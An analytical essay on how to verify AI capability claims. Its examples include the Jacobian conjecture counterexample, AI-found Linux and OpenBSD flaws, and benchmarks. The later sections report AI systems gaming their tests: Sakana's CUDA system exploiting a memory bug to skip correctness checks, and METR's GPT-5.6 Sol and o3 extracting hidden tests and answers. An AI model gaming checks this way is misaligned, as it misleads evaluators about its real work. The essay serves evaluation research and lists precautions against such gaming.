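People can give a model this assurance without knowing whether it is true. OpenAI did so for an open question about networks of points and lines. In *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”*, it told GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to assume that a complete proof existed, to spend at least eight hours before giving up, and not to answer that the problem was open. The model found a proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that most of the prompt was there to make the model put in the necessary effort.

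Huang could defend his estimate in the same way, by telling the model in one set of runs that somebody had proved the conjecture and in another that somebody had disproved it. One of the statements would be false, but both sets would receive the same encouragement. As he says, this would roughly double the cost of generating the attempts. Checking them could take more work, because a model told that a false theorem has been proved may produce a convincing but wrong proof. GPT-5.5 Pro reported its failure in trial 2, but all eight trials concerned a true theorem, so they don't show what it would do with a false one.

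The existence claim would hold even if the hint helped much more than Huang assumes. Suppose that without the hint, only one disproof attempt in 100 succeeded. With an equal number of proof attempts, a correct disproof would take about 26 million reasoning tokens on average, compared with the 31 million output tokens Claude used on the Riemann hypothesis. An AI company can easily afford that for one problem. But in April 2026 nobody knew which famous conjecture would be resolved, and searching 100 of them at that rate would have taken up to 2.6 billion tokens and required experts to read up to 20,000 attempts.

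Eight more trials that omit the opening message and neutrally ask the model to prove or disprove the conjecture could measure the effect of the assurance. They would take only about a million tokens if the model worked as long as before. The token counts would show whether it gave up sooner, though in Huang's trials the one failure used more tokens than any success.

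## The Jacobian counterexample: a result anyone can check

Anyone who can differentiate a polynomial can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Levent Alpöge posted on X on 19 July 2026. It is three lines long, whereas a disproof of the sum-product conjecture takes a specialist to check. Alpöge credited Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released in June, with the work that led to the counterexample. The counterexample proves that the conjecture is false, but it doesn't show how much of that work the model did.

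### Reversing a polynomial map

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, and each output is a polynomial in the inputs. Sometimes another polynomial map undoes it. For example, (x, y) → (x + y², y) has the inverse (x, y) → (x - y², y). But (x, y) → (x², y) has no inverse, because it sends both (1, 0) and (-1, 0) to (1, 0).

Near any point, a polynomial map behaves almost like a linear map. The coefficients of that linear map are the partial derivatives, which measure how fast each output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. They form a square table called the Jacobian matrix. If the determinant of this matrix isn't zero at a point, the map is reversible in some small region around that point. The map that sends (x, y) to (x², y) has determinant 2x, which is zero along the line x = 0, where the map folds the plane.

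The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps whose Jacobian determinant is never zero, even for complex inputs. The determinant of such a map must be constant, because every non-constant polynomial is zero for some complex inputs. According to the conjecture, the map then has a polynomial inverse, so a polynomial map that is reversible near every point is reversible as a whole. With one variable this is easy to prove, because a polynomial with a constant, non-zero derivative has the form ax + b.

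Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, which takes its title from Alpöge's post, recounts the conjecture's history. Ludwig Kraus stated the two-variable version in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller generalised it to any number of variables in 1939. Many people claimed proofs, including the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, but all contained errors. But Wang did prove the conjecture for maps of degree at most 2, and Moh confirmed it for two-variable maps of degree up to 100, as Gao (2026) explains in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*.

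A counterexample needed only a constant determinant and two points with the same image. In 2017, a Math Stack Exchange user remarked that, for all anyone knew, a smart undergraduate could simply write one down.

### The check by hand

Alpöge's map sends (x, y, z) to three outputs:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x - 3x²y - x³z

At (0, 0, -1/4), every term is zero except the first, so the outputs are (-1/4, 0, 0). At (1, -3/2, 13/2), xy is -3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both -1/2, and

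f₁ = (-1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = -13/16 + 9/16 = -1/4

f₂ = -3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(-1/2) = -12/8 + 39/8 - 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 - 13/2 = 0.

The third point, (-1, 3/2, 13/2), differs from the second only in the signs of x and y. Changing both signs leaves f₁ unchanged and reverses the signs of f₂ and f₃, which are both zero at the second point. So all three points go to (-1/4, 0, 0), and the map has no inverse.

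We still have to show that the determinant is constant, and we can use a symmetry of the map to shorten the work. Replacing (x, y, z) with (tx, y/t, z/t²), for any non-zero t, changes the outputs to f₁/t², f₂/t and tf₃. The inputs and outputs are multiplied by the same three factors in a different order, so the determinant is the same at both points. Choosing t = 1/x moves any point with x ≠ 0 to (1, s, w), where s = xy and w = x²z. A polynomial that equals -2 wherever x ≠ 0 must also equal -2 where x = 0, so it is enough to check points with x = 1.

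The partial derivatives at (1, s, w) are:

| | With respect to x | With respect to y | With respect to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 7s³ + 6s⁴ + 3s(1 + s)²w | 8s + 21s² + 12s³ + 3(1 + s)²w | (1 + s)³ |
| f₂ | 12s² + 18s³ + 3(1 + s)(1 + 3s)w | 1 + 24s + 27s² + 6(1 + s)w | 3(1 + s)² |
| f₃ | 2 - 6s - 3w | -3 | -1 |

Adding a multiple of one row to another doesn't change a determinant. Add (1 + s)³ times the last row to the first row, and 3(1 + s)² times the last row to the second. The third column is now zero except for the -1 at the bottom, so the determinant is -1 times that of the four entries at the top left. Adding the first column of these four entries to the second leaves the rows (A, -(1 + s)) and (B, -2), where

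A = 2 - 12s² - 9s³ - 3(1 + s)²w

B = 6 - 6s - 18s² - 6(1 + s)w.

The determinant of the four entries is -2A + (1 + s)B. Multiplied out, this is

(-4 + 24s² + 18s³ + 6(1 + s)²w) + (6 - 24s² - 18s³ - 6(1 + s)²w) = 2.

The full determinant is therefore -2 at every point, and the conjecture is false for three variables.

*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) gives an argument that can replace the three points and avoids fractions. If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, none of its outputs is a product of two non-constant polynomials. Here f₃ = x(2 - 3xy - x²z) is such a product, so the map has no polynomial inverse.

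### Checks by machine

Other people checked the map within hours. In *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said it had already been verified in Lean when he woke up the next morning. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a teacher's short check in Mathematica, a program for algebra.

A more thorough check used Isabelle, a proof assistant developed separately from Lean. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) entered the three polynomials as formal expressions and defined partial differentiation by its usual rules. They proved that these rules give the ordinary derivatives of calculus, then derived all nine entries of the Jacobian matrix and its determinant, -2. They also proved that the three points are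 distinct but have the same image, and that the map has no polynomial inverse. Multiplying the first output by -1/2 gives a version with determinant 1.

Ramos and colleagues say they used AI to help write the proof, but Isabelle checked the final result. The formal statement could still be wrong, a risk that Problem 124 illustrated, but that risk is small here because the conjecture needs only a few short definitions.

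The proof also covers every number of variables above three, because one can add inputs that the map leaves unchanged. Adding inputs can't extend the proof down to two variables. Ramos and colleagues make no claim about the two-variable case, and Gao's paper, revised in November 2026, still lists it as open.

### The odds of finding the map blindly

Terence Tao tried to convey how surprising the map looks on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map has degree seven, so its derivatives have degree at most six and its determinant could have degree up to 18. A general polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has

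C(21, 3) = 1,330

coefficients, and all but the constant one have to vanish. That makes up to 1,329 conditions. (Tao prints 1,299, but his own formula gives 1,329.) He compares them with the 120 coefficients of one general polynomial of degree seven. A map has three such polynomials, so there are 360 coefficients to choose. With so many more conditions than coefficients, Tao called the construction "a massive miracle" at first sight, and thought brute force very unlikely to find it.

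Suppose a guesser picks all 360 coefficients at random from the whole numbers from -12 to 12, a range that includes every coefficient in Alpöge's map. The chance of hitting his map is 25^-360, so a success would give about 1,672 bits of evidence against chance. There are infinitely many other counterexamples that would have done just as well, because a linear change of variables turns one into another. But even if the guesser needed to get only 300 of the coefficients right, a success would give 1,393 bits, far more than any realistic number of attempts could explain.

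The number of conditions does not measure how unlikely a solution is, because the conditions overlap a great deal. The map (x + p(y, z), y, z) has Jacobian determinant 1 for every polynomial p, and a p of degree seven has 36 free coefficients. The 1,329 conditions are therefore easy to meet, but these maps are all invertible, and it is very hard to find a map that meets the conditions and has no inverse.

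Pissolato's *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) proves that the conjecture holds for typical maps and concludes that any counterexample in two variables must be rare. But a typical map of degree above one doesn't have a constant Jacobian determinant, so the theorem reveals little about how rare counterexamples are among maps that do, which are the only ones worth searching.

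### Better baselines

Someone looking for a counterexample would restrict the form of the map rather than choose 360 coefficients at random. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen argue in *Jacobian Conjecture* that simple properties explain which terms appear in the map, though not their coefficients. If a map has the symmetry from the hand check, contains no power of z above the first, and has outputs of degree at most 7, 6 and 4, then only 16 terms are possible: seven in f₁, six in f₂ and three in f₃, all of which appear in Alpöge's map.

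| What the searcher assumes | Coefficients to find | Conditions on the determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Three polynomials of degree 7 | 360 | up to 1,329 |
| Polynomials of degrees 7, 6 and 4 | 239 | up to 679 |
| The same degrees, no higher power of z, and the symmetry | 16 | up to 18 |
| Van den Essen's simplest choices | 6 | up to 9 |

Guessing 16 coefficients from the same range would give exactly this map with probability 25^-16, equivalent to about 74 bits. But with so few unknowns, someone could solve the equations instead of guessing.

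Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, did this by hand. After seeing the counterexample, he wanted to know how somebody could have found it without AI. He began with x + x²y, the simplest polynomial that splits into factors but whose partial derivatives could still belong to a map with a constant determinant. A known theorem rules out this polynomial for two-variable maps, so he added a third variable and tried x + x²y + x³z as one of the outputs, with the other two linear in z.

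The determinant then contains no power of z above z². Setting the coefficient of z² to zero suggested the forms u³z and xu²z for the terms with z in the other two outputs. The coefficient of z then led him to u = 1 + λxy, for some number λ, and left only a few other unknown numbers. The remaining conditions determined all of these numbers. The last condition was 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, whose only solution is λ = -2/3. Rescaling the variables turns the result into Alpöge's map.

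Van den Essen says he made the simplest and most likely choice at every step, but he already knew that a counterexample existed, so his account doesn't show that the search was easy. He started from x + x²y because a former student had pointed out that the third output of Alpöge's map factorises. At first he thought it was too much to hope that this polynomial would extend to a counterexample. He had not found this route in more than 40 years of work on the problem.

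Tao's explanation starts with multiplying polynomials. The cubic (t - 1)(t - 2)(t - 3) can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes to the linear factor. Multiplication sends all three pairs to the same cubic, and it is a polynomial map because the coefficients of a product are polynomials in the coefficients of its factors. If the linear and quadratic factors share no root, a small change to the cubic moves each root only slightly, so one can still tell which root belongs to which factor. One could still double one factor and halve the other without changing the product, but Tao removes this freedom with an extra equation. The map is then reversible near every point, even though it is three-to-one.

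This is almost a counterexample, but the pairs of factors form a curved four-dimensional space. Tao fixes one coefficient of the cubic, which leaves a three-dimensional space, and shows that polynomial formulas can straighten it into ordinary space. He does not have a fully satisfactory geometric explanation for this last step.

Two days later, the mathematician David Speyer gave a more classical explanation, which Gao develops. Two tangent lines to a parabola pass through each point outside it. So the map that takes a tangent line and a distance along it, and returns the point reached, sends two different inputs to the same outside point. Its determinant is zero only at distance zero, on the curve itself. For a suitable cubic curve, three tangents pass through a typical point. Speyer's construction adds a third variable and multiplies and divides the coordinates by one another so that the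 factor causing the zero cancels. The outputs are still polynomials only if certain divisions leave no remainder. The simplest curve that meets this condition gives Alpöge's map.

All three explanations came after the answer, so they work like the hints Gowers proposed for measuring a proof. They suggest that a short hint, such as "look for a map with this symmetry", would have made the problem much easier. Suppose the symmetry multiplies each variable by t raised to an integer power from -3 to 3, and each output has a degree from 1 to 7. A blind search would then have 7^6, or 117,649, combinations to try, so specifying the right one takes about 17 bits of information. At one minute per combination, a program could try them all in 82 days on one computer.

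Some of these combinations would take much longer than a minute, and the program would have to recognise the rare solution that isn't invertible. Still, Tao's remark about brute force applies only to a search through general polynomials. Someone who thought of the symmetry could plausibly have found the map with ordinary algebra software. The map therefore rules out blind luck but not a long computation guided by one good idea, and the three polynomials don't show who had that idea.

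### Who produced the map

The mathematics doesn't depend on whether a model found the map. The three polynomials would be the same if a person had found them and credited a model. In *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture*, Meng and Yang (2026) use Alpöge's map to disprove a related conjecture. They say that they rely on his announcement only for the map and its origin, and that readers can check the rest by hand.

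The claim that Claude can find such a map therefore rests on the word of Alpöge and his employer. Nothing suggests that they are wrong about Claude's involvement, but "found using Claude" could mean many things. Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, with suggesting the problem. Roytburg describes Alpöge as a Harvard valedictorian who has spent a decade using algorithms on this kind of problem. He could have told Claude only to settle the conjecture, or to look for a symmetric counterexample in three variables. In the second case, he would have supplied most of what separates the first row of the table from the third. The map's neatly factored form suggests that somebody had a structure in mind, but software can also factorise a polynomial after a search has found it.

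Mathew told Fortune that one can check that the map is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Tao and Speyer soon offered an explanation of why the map works, but there is still no account of how Claude found it. Monash Lens reported in July that neither the prompts nor the model's output was public, and Alpöge didn't answer Fortune's request for comment.

In August, Anthropic disclosed in a footnote to its post about the Riemann hypothesis that the prompt that helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture had included "similar encouragement" to the messages Claude received during the Riemann work. Anthropic didn't say there whether the prompt also contained mathematical hints, whether it asked for a counterexample, or how many attempts came before. It published detailed transcripts of the Riemann work with the post, but it doesn't seem to have released any for the Jacobian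 conjecture.

Some users tried to reconstruct the missing reasoning. In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, SonOfLilit describes giving one copy of Claude Fable the finished map and asking it to write a guide to finding the map without giving the answer away. A second copy then tried to follow the guide. SonOfLilit removed details when the task was too easy, added hints when it was too hard, and eventually got a successful run. This shows that the model can reach the map with enough help. But the first copy knew the answer and may have put much of it into the guide, and the original run may have gone quite differently.

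The model could also have relied on memory. A published counterexample to such a famous conjecture would almost certainly have been noticed, but the model could have read an idea that leads to one. In September, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quoted a statement by the third author of a mathematics paper. The author had learned that a draft of the paper had been publicly available since January 2025, and believed that AI models had since taken it in. A graduate student had also sent the author an AI-written document on how the draft relates to a seven-page "AI paper", in a file named jacobian.pdf. Claude Fable 5 came out 17 months after the draft went online, so its training data could have included the draft. But in the quoted statement, the author gives no evidence that it did and doesn't claim that the draft contained the idea behind Alpöge's map.

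*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post written two days after the announcement, provides slight evidence against simple recall. It describes asking Claude what mathematicians had believed before anyone found a counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one. A model that had memorised the map as a counterexample would probably have answered differently, though Claude could still have known the ingredients.

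Outsiders can test part of this because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public before the counterexample appeared. They could turn off web search and ask the model many times, without hints, to prove or disprove the three-variable case. If all 20 of 20 attempts failed, they could say with 95% confidence that its success rate on that prompt is below 14%. A single success would show that the model can find a counterexample without Alpöge's help.

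## Software results confirmed by running them: security flaws and faster code

Programmers can check many claims about software by running it, much as readers can check Alpöge's map with algebra. They can run a program on an input that a model produced to crash it, or time a model's faster version of a program against the original. These checks are quick and don't require trusting the model, but they prove the claim only if nothing else could have produced the same result.

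### One new flaw among a hundred runs

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) describes testing OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on a flaw he had already found himself in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, chosen to include everything needed to understand the flaw. He also told it which class of flaw to look for and asked it to report nothing rather than a flaw that wasn't there.

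Heelan ran this 100 times. o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, concluded in 66 that the code had no flaw, and produced 28 false reports. These figures add up to 102, so either one count is slightly off or some runs produced more than one report. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

He then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code and ran it another 100 times. It found the known flaw once. If the extra code had made no difference, a split as uneven as 8 and 1 would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time, so the drop is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

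Heelan noticed a report of a similar flaw in the outputs of the other runs, one he hadn't known about. The flaw was real, and his post links to the fix. That single report is enough to show that o3 can find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, at least when an expert chooses the code and names the class of flaw.

The location of the flaw alone would be weaker evidence, because a guesser who knew the class of flaw would consider only the places where one could arise. If there were 50 such places, 100 random guesses would include the right one 87% of the time, compared with less than 1% if the guesses were spread over all 12,000 lines. o3's report also explained, step by step, how the fault comes about and why the rest of the code doesn't prevent it. Like a derivation in contest mathematics, that explanation is far harder to guess than the answer alone.

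The false reports determine how much expert time it takes to use the model, but they don't weaken the claim that it can find a real flaw. In the test with 3,300 lines of code, an expert would read 4.5 reports for each correct one. With 12,000 lines, Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. If an expert needs half an hour per report, finding a real flaw takes a little over two hours of reading in the smaller test and about 25 hours in the larger one.

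Heelan's experience shows how easily a correct output can go unnoticed. o3's report on the new flaw made him realise that his proposed fix for the old one was insufficient. He then went back to the earlier outputs and found that some had already described the problem. He concedes that with so many false reports, he can't be sure he would have read each one carefully enough to notice. In a reply to a reader, he added that it doesn't matter if 99% of the results are nonsense, as long as some mechanism verifies them.

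### A thousand runs and an automatic check

In Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report giving the model a program's source code on a computer without internet access, with a short prompt asking it to find a security flaw. The model could run the program to check whether a suspected flaw was real. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers told each copy to focus on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws.

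Many of the flaws involve a program reading or writing memory it shouldn't access. A standard tool can detect this while the program runs, so nobody has to judge whether the model's explanation is convincing. Carlini and colleagues say the tool perfectly separates real flaws of this type from imagined ones. They had earlier sent the Firefox browser's developers 112 reports from Claude Opus 4.6, all of which turned out to be real.

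The oldest flaw they describe had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. They found it during a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found it cost under $50, but they warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody can know beforehand which run will succeed. If "several dozen" means 40, the average cost per finding was under $500. A similar search of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. It found a 16-year-old flaw and several others.

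A thousand runs found this one flaw, but most of them were working on other files, so the success rate can't be taken as one in a thousand. The model might find the flaw in most runs that start on the right file, or in very few. Measuring that rate would take repeated runs on the same file.

Memory is unlikely to explain the discovery of previously unknown flaws. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model can't recall a flaw nobody knew about, which is partly why they turned to unknown flaws. When they tested Mythos on published flaws, it sometimes referred to published instructions for exploiting them.

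Their larger claim, that Mythos had found thousands of further serious flaws, was much harder to check. Over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired in April, so Anthropic withheld the details. Outside experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. But Anthropic sends reviewers its most severe findings first, so these reports may not be typical.

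Anthropic also published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the withheld documents, which will let it prove later that it had them in April. According to a footnote, the fingerprints prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty".

### Working exploits

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to do something the system should prevent. Exploits are easier to check than written reports because they either work or don't. Many tests hide a secret text, called a flag, on the target system, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the flag. If the flag is long and random, the model has practically no chance of guessing it.

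Mythos also differed most clearly from earlier models in its ability to build exploits. Opus 4.6 had turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos, it produced 181 working exploits. These attacked a test version of one part of the browser, without some of Firefox's other defences, so they don't show that the model could take over a fully protected browser. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the ability to build complete attacks concerned them most.

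The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Mythos on tasks with hidden flags. It published success rates averaged over five runs for recent models and ten for older ones, so the results don't depend on someone picking the best run.

### What AISLE's small models were told

Within two days of Anthropic's announcement, the security firm AISLE replied that much of this work didn't require Mythos. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the firm extracted the code containing a flaw Anthropic had showcased in another operating system, FreeBSD, and gave it to eight small or cheap models. All eight recognised the flaw in a single reply, without tools. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens.

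The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One of the eight models explained it fully, and another classified the code as sound. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a similar experiment by the company Vidoc, in which Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the models received very detailed context, including which code to examine. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack.

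The location is a large hint. Fort notes that a search often covers hundreds of thousands of files. Picking the right file from 100,000 provides about 17 bits of information, and picking the right function within it adds more. Knowing where to look also spares the model from reading irrelevant code. In Heelan's test, o3's success rate fell from 8% to 1% when the amount of code increased less than fourfold.

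Fort acknowledges that the models were given the relevant code, and sometimes further hints, and that they did better than they would have searching a whole program. He answers that a well-designed system narrows the search anyway, as Anthropic's does when it sends each copy of Mythos to a different file. A cheap model could also examine every function in turn, so nobody would need to know in advance which one mattered.

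That would work if the cheap model stayed quiet about sound code. After a reader raised the point, AISLE ran six models three times each on the FreeBSD function before and after its repair. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. A report of a flaw was therefore only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was there, which makes it worth

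log2 (1 / (12/18)) = log2 1.5 ≈ 0.6 bits.

If one function in 1,000 contained a serious flaw and the models behaved the same way on all of them, they would flag the flawed function along with about 666 sound ones. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code may be quite different, because all the figures come from one function that had recently contained a flaw.

One of the six models, GPT-OSS-120b, was right in every run. But it judged the repaired code only three times, so its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence). Fort agrees that most of the models would overwhelm software maintainers with false reports, and says this is why the system around the model matters so much.

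In a discussion of the essay on LessWrong, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort pointed to AISLE's discoveries in real software, where the firm claims over 180 confirmed flaws in more than 30 projects. This is good evidence that people could find serious flaws with AI before Mythos, but not that small models can do so, because AISLE used a range of models, including some of Anthropic's.

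Both firms benefit if people believe their results. Anthropic announced its findings alongside a programme that gave selected companies access to Mythos, and has since divided the programme into three tiers that security teams can apply for (Anthropic, 2026). AISLE runs a competing system, and its *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* argues for specialist systems over the largest models. These interests matter little for a flaw that the software's own developers have confirmed and repaired, but they matter more for claims that only the firm can check, such as the number of unpublished flaws, and for the firm's choice of experiments.

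Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes from public evidence that Mythos was a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in discovering flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in computing credits to the search, and earlier models might also have found many of these flaws with that much funding. The increase may therefore be due more to the number of attempts than to a higher success rate.

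Sources also disagree about how much checking Mythos's reports need. Mythos gave the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, one report of a real but minor flaw and four false reports. According to Epoch AI, the maintainers still remarked on how few false reports there were. Tenable, a security company that sells its own tools, found the results noisy and wrote in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that they required heavy validation.

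### Faster code that exploited the test

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that uses language models to write CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested the system on the 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark. They reported a median speed-up of 1.52 times on the 186 tasks where the new program was at least as fast as the standard one, and 1.34 times over all 250 tasks. They claimed a speed-up of 50 times or more for some operations, and released over 17,000 programs that they described as verified.

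A program passed if its output matched a reference program's, and a timer then measured its speed. Outsiders couldn't reproduce some of the speed-ups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes Sakana, which admitted within days that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

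A program can pass a test of correctness and speed without computing anything. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes programs that do nothing, but the test reads its result from memory that still holds the reference program's answer, so it records a correct output and a time close to zero. Other programs do their work where the timer doesn't measure it, or call existing software instead of the new code they were supposed to contain.

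Sakana's system made such faults more likely to surface because it generated many candidates and kept the fastest. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits the test and appears 50 times faster, while legitimate candidates are at most twice as fast. A search through 1,000 candidates then has a 63% chance of including at least one that exploits the test, in which case the system will select such a candidate over any legitimate one.

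Sakana published a stricter test in September 2025 in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A new version of Sakana's system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49 times after the researchers excluded tasks that programs could exploit. The paper also gives examples of false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

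KernelBench tested each program on inputs of only one size and type. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) notes that a program can pass such a test and still fail on other data. Similarly, a formal statement can be correct but not express the intended conjecture. Sakana's stricter test varies the inputs and starting conditions and measures the running time in several ways.

Some impossible results are easy to catch by calculation. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab uses the example of multiplying two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. The usual method takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations, and Nvidia's H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion such operations per second. The multiplication therefore takes at least

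137 × 10^9 / (990 × 10^12) seconds ≈ 0.14 milliseconds.

If a program that uses this method appears to finish sooner, something is wrong with the program or the timer.

A huge speed-up can also be real but unimpressive. One of Sakana's 50-fold gains was for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, a table of numbers that is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. Multiplying an n-by-n table by a diagonal one of the same size needs only n² multiplications, but a program that ignores the zeros' positions performs n³. A 50-fold gain over that program mainly shows that the program was wasteful. METR, which evaluates AI models, had found about 40 faulty tasks in KernelBench, some because their reference programs were inefficient.

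### From 11 hours to more than 270

METR ran into the same problem on a larger scale in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's own tasks. METR measures a model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

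METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model submitted code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

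| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of ability. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating would inflate the estimate if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve, and it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

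METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

The cheating runs prove that GPT-5.6 Sol can find and exploit weaknesses in a test environment. This skill is closely related to the one Mythos used on OpenBSD, but METR had set out to measure a different one.

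o3 also exploited tests. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, METR had reported that it often solved research engineering tasks by exploiting the environment instead of doing the intended work. This doesn't cast doubt on the flaw that o3 found in Linux. Heelan gave it no tools and no automatic grader, so it had nothing to exploit and could only write a report for him to read.

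### What a checker must exclude

For one passing run to prove that a model achieved a result, the checker must rule out every other likely way to pass. These failures suggest what to look for.

| Other way to pass | Precaution |
|---|---|
| The model reads the expected answer or the hidden tests | Keep both off the computer the model uses |
| The program changes the check or avoids it | Run the check afterwards, in a separate environment that the program can't alter |
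| The program works only on the tested inputs | Draw new inputs once the program is final |
| The test passes for an unrelated reason | Make sure that it fails when the claimed cause is absent |
| The timer is wrong | Time the program in several ways and compare the result with the hardware's limit |

Repairing a program removes the security flaw claimed to cause a crash. CyberGym, a benchmark that Epoch AI describes, accepts an input that crashes the original program only if it doesn't crash the repaired version. If it crashes both, the model may have found a different fault. For faster code, the simplest control is to submit a program that does nothing. If that program passes, no other result from the test can be trusted.

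Even a careful checker will sometimes accept a wrong output. If it does so with probability e, a pass provides at most log2(1/e) bits of evidence, or about 13 bits when e = 1/10,000. Sakana's archive contains roughly 30,000 programs, and selecting one from that many can offset about 15 bits. If all 30,000 were wrong and the checker's errors were independent, about three would pass on average, and there would be a 95% chance that at least one passed.

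The value of e can also rise during a search, because a model rewarded for passing may learn to look for gaps in the checks. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that after it closes known loopholes, new ones appear that are often harder to detect. It advises inspecting high-scoring programs carefully, even when they have passed automatic checks.

Inspection is practical because one sound result is enough to prove that a capability exists. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes such a review of Sakana's archive. For each of 59 tasks, the review started with the fastest program marked as correct and looked for signs that it exploited the test or merely called existing software. If there were any, the review rejected the program and moved on to the next fastest, until one passed or none were left.
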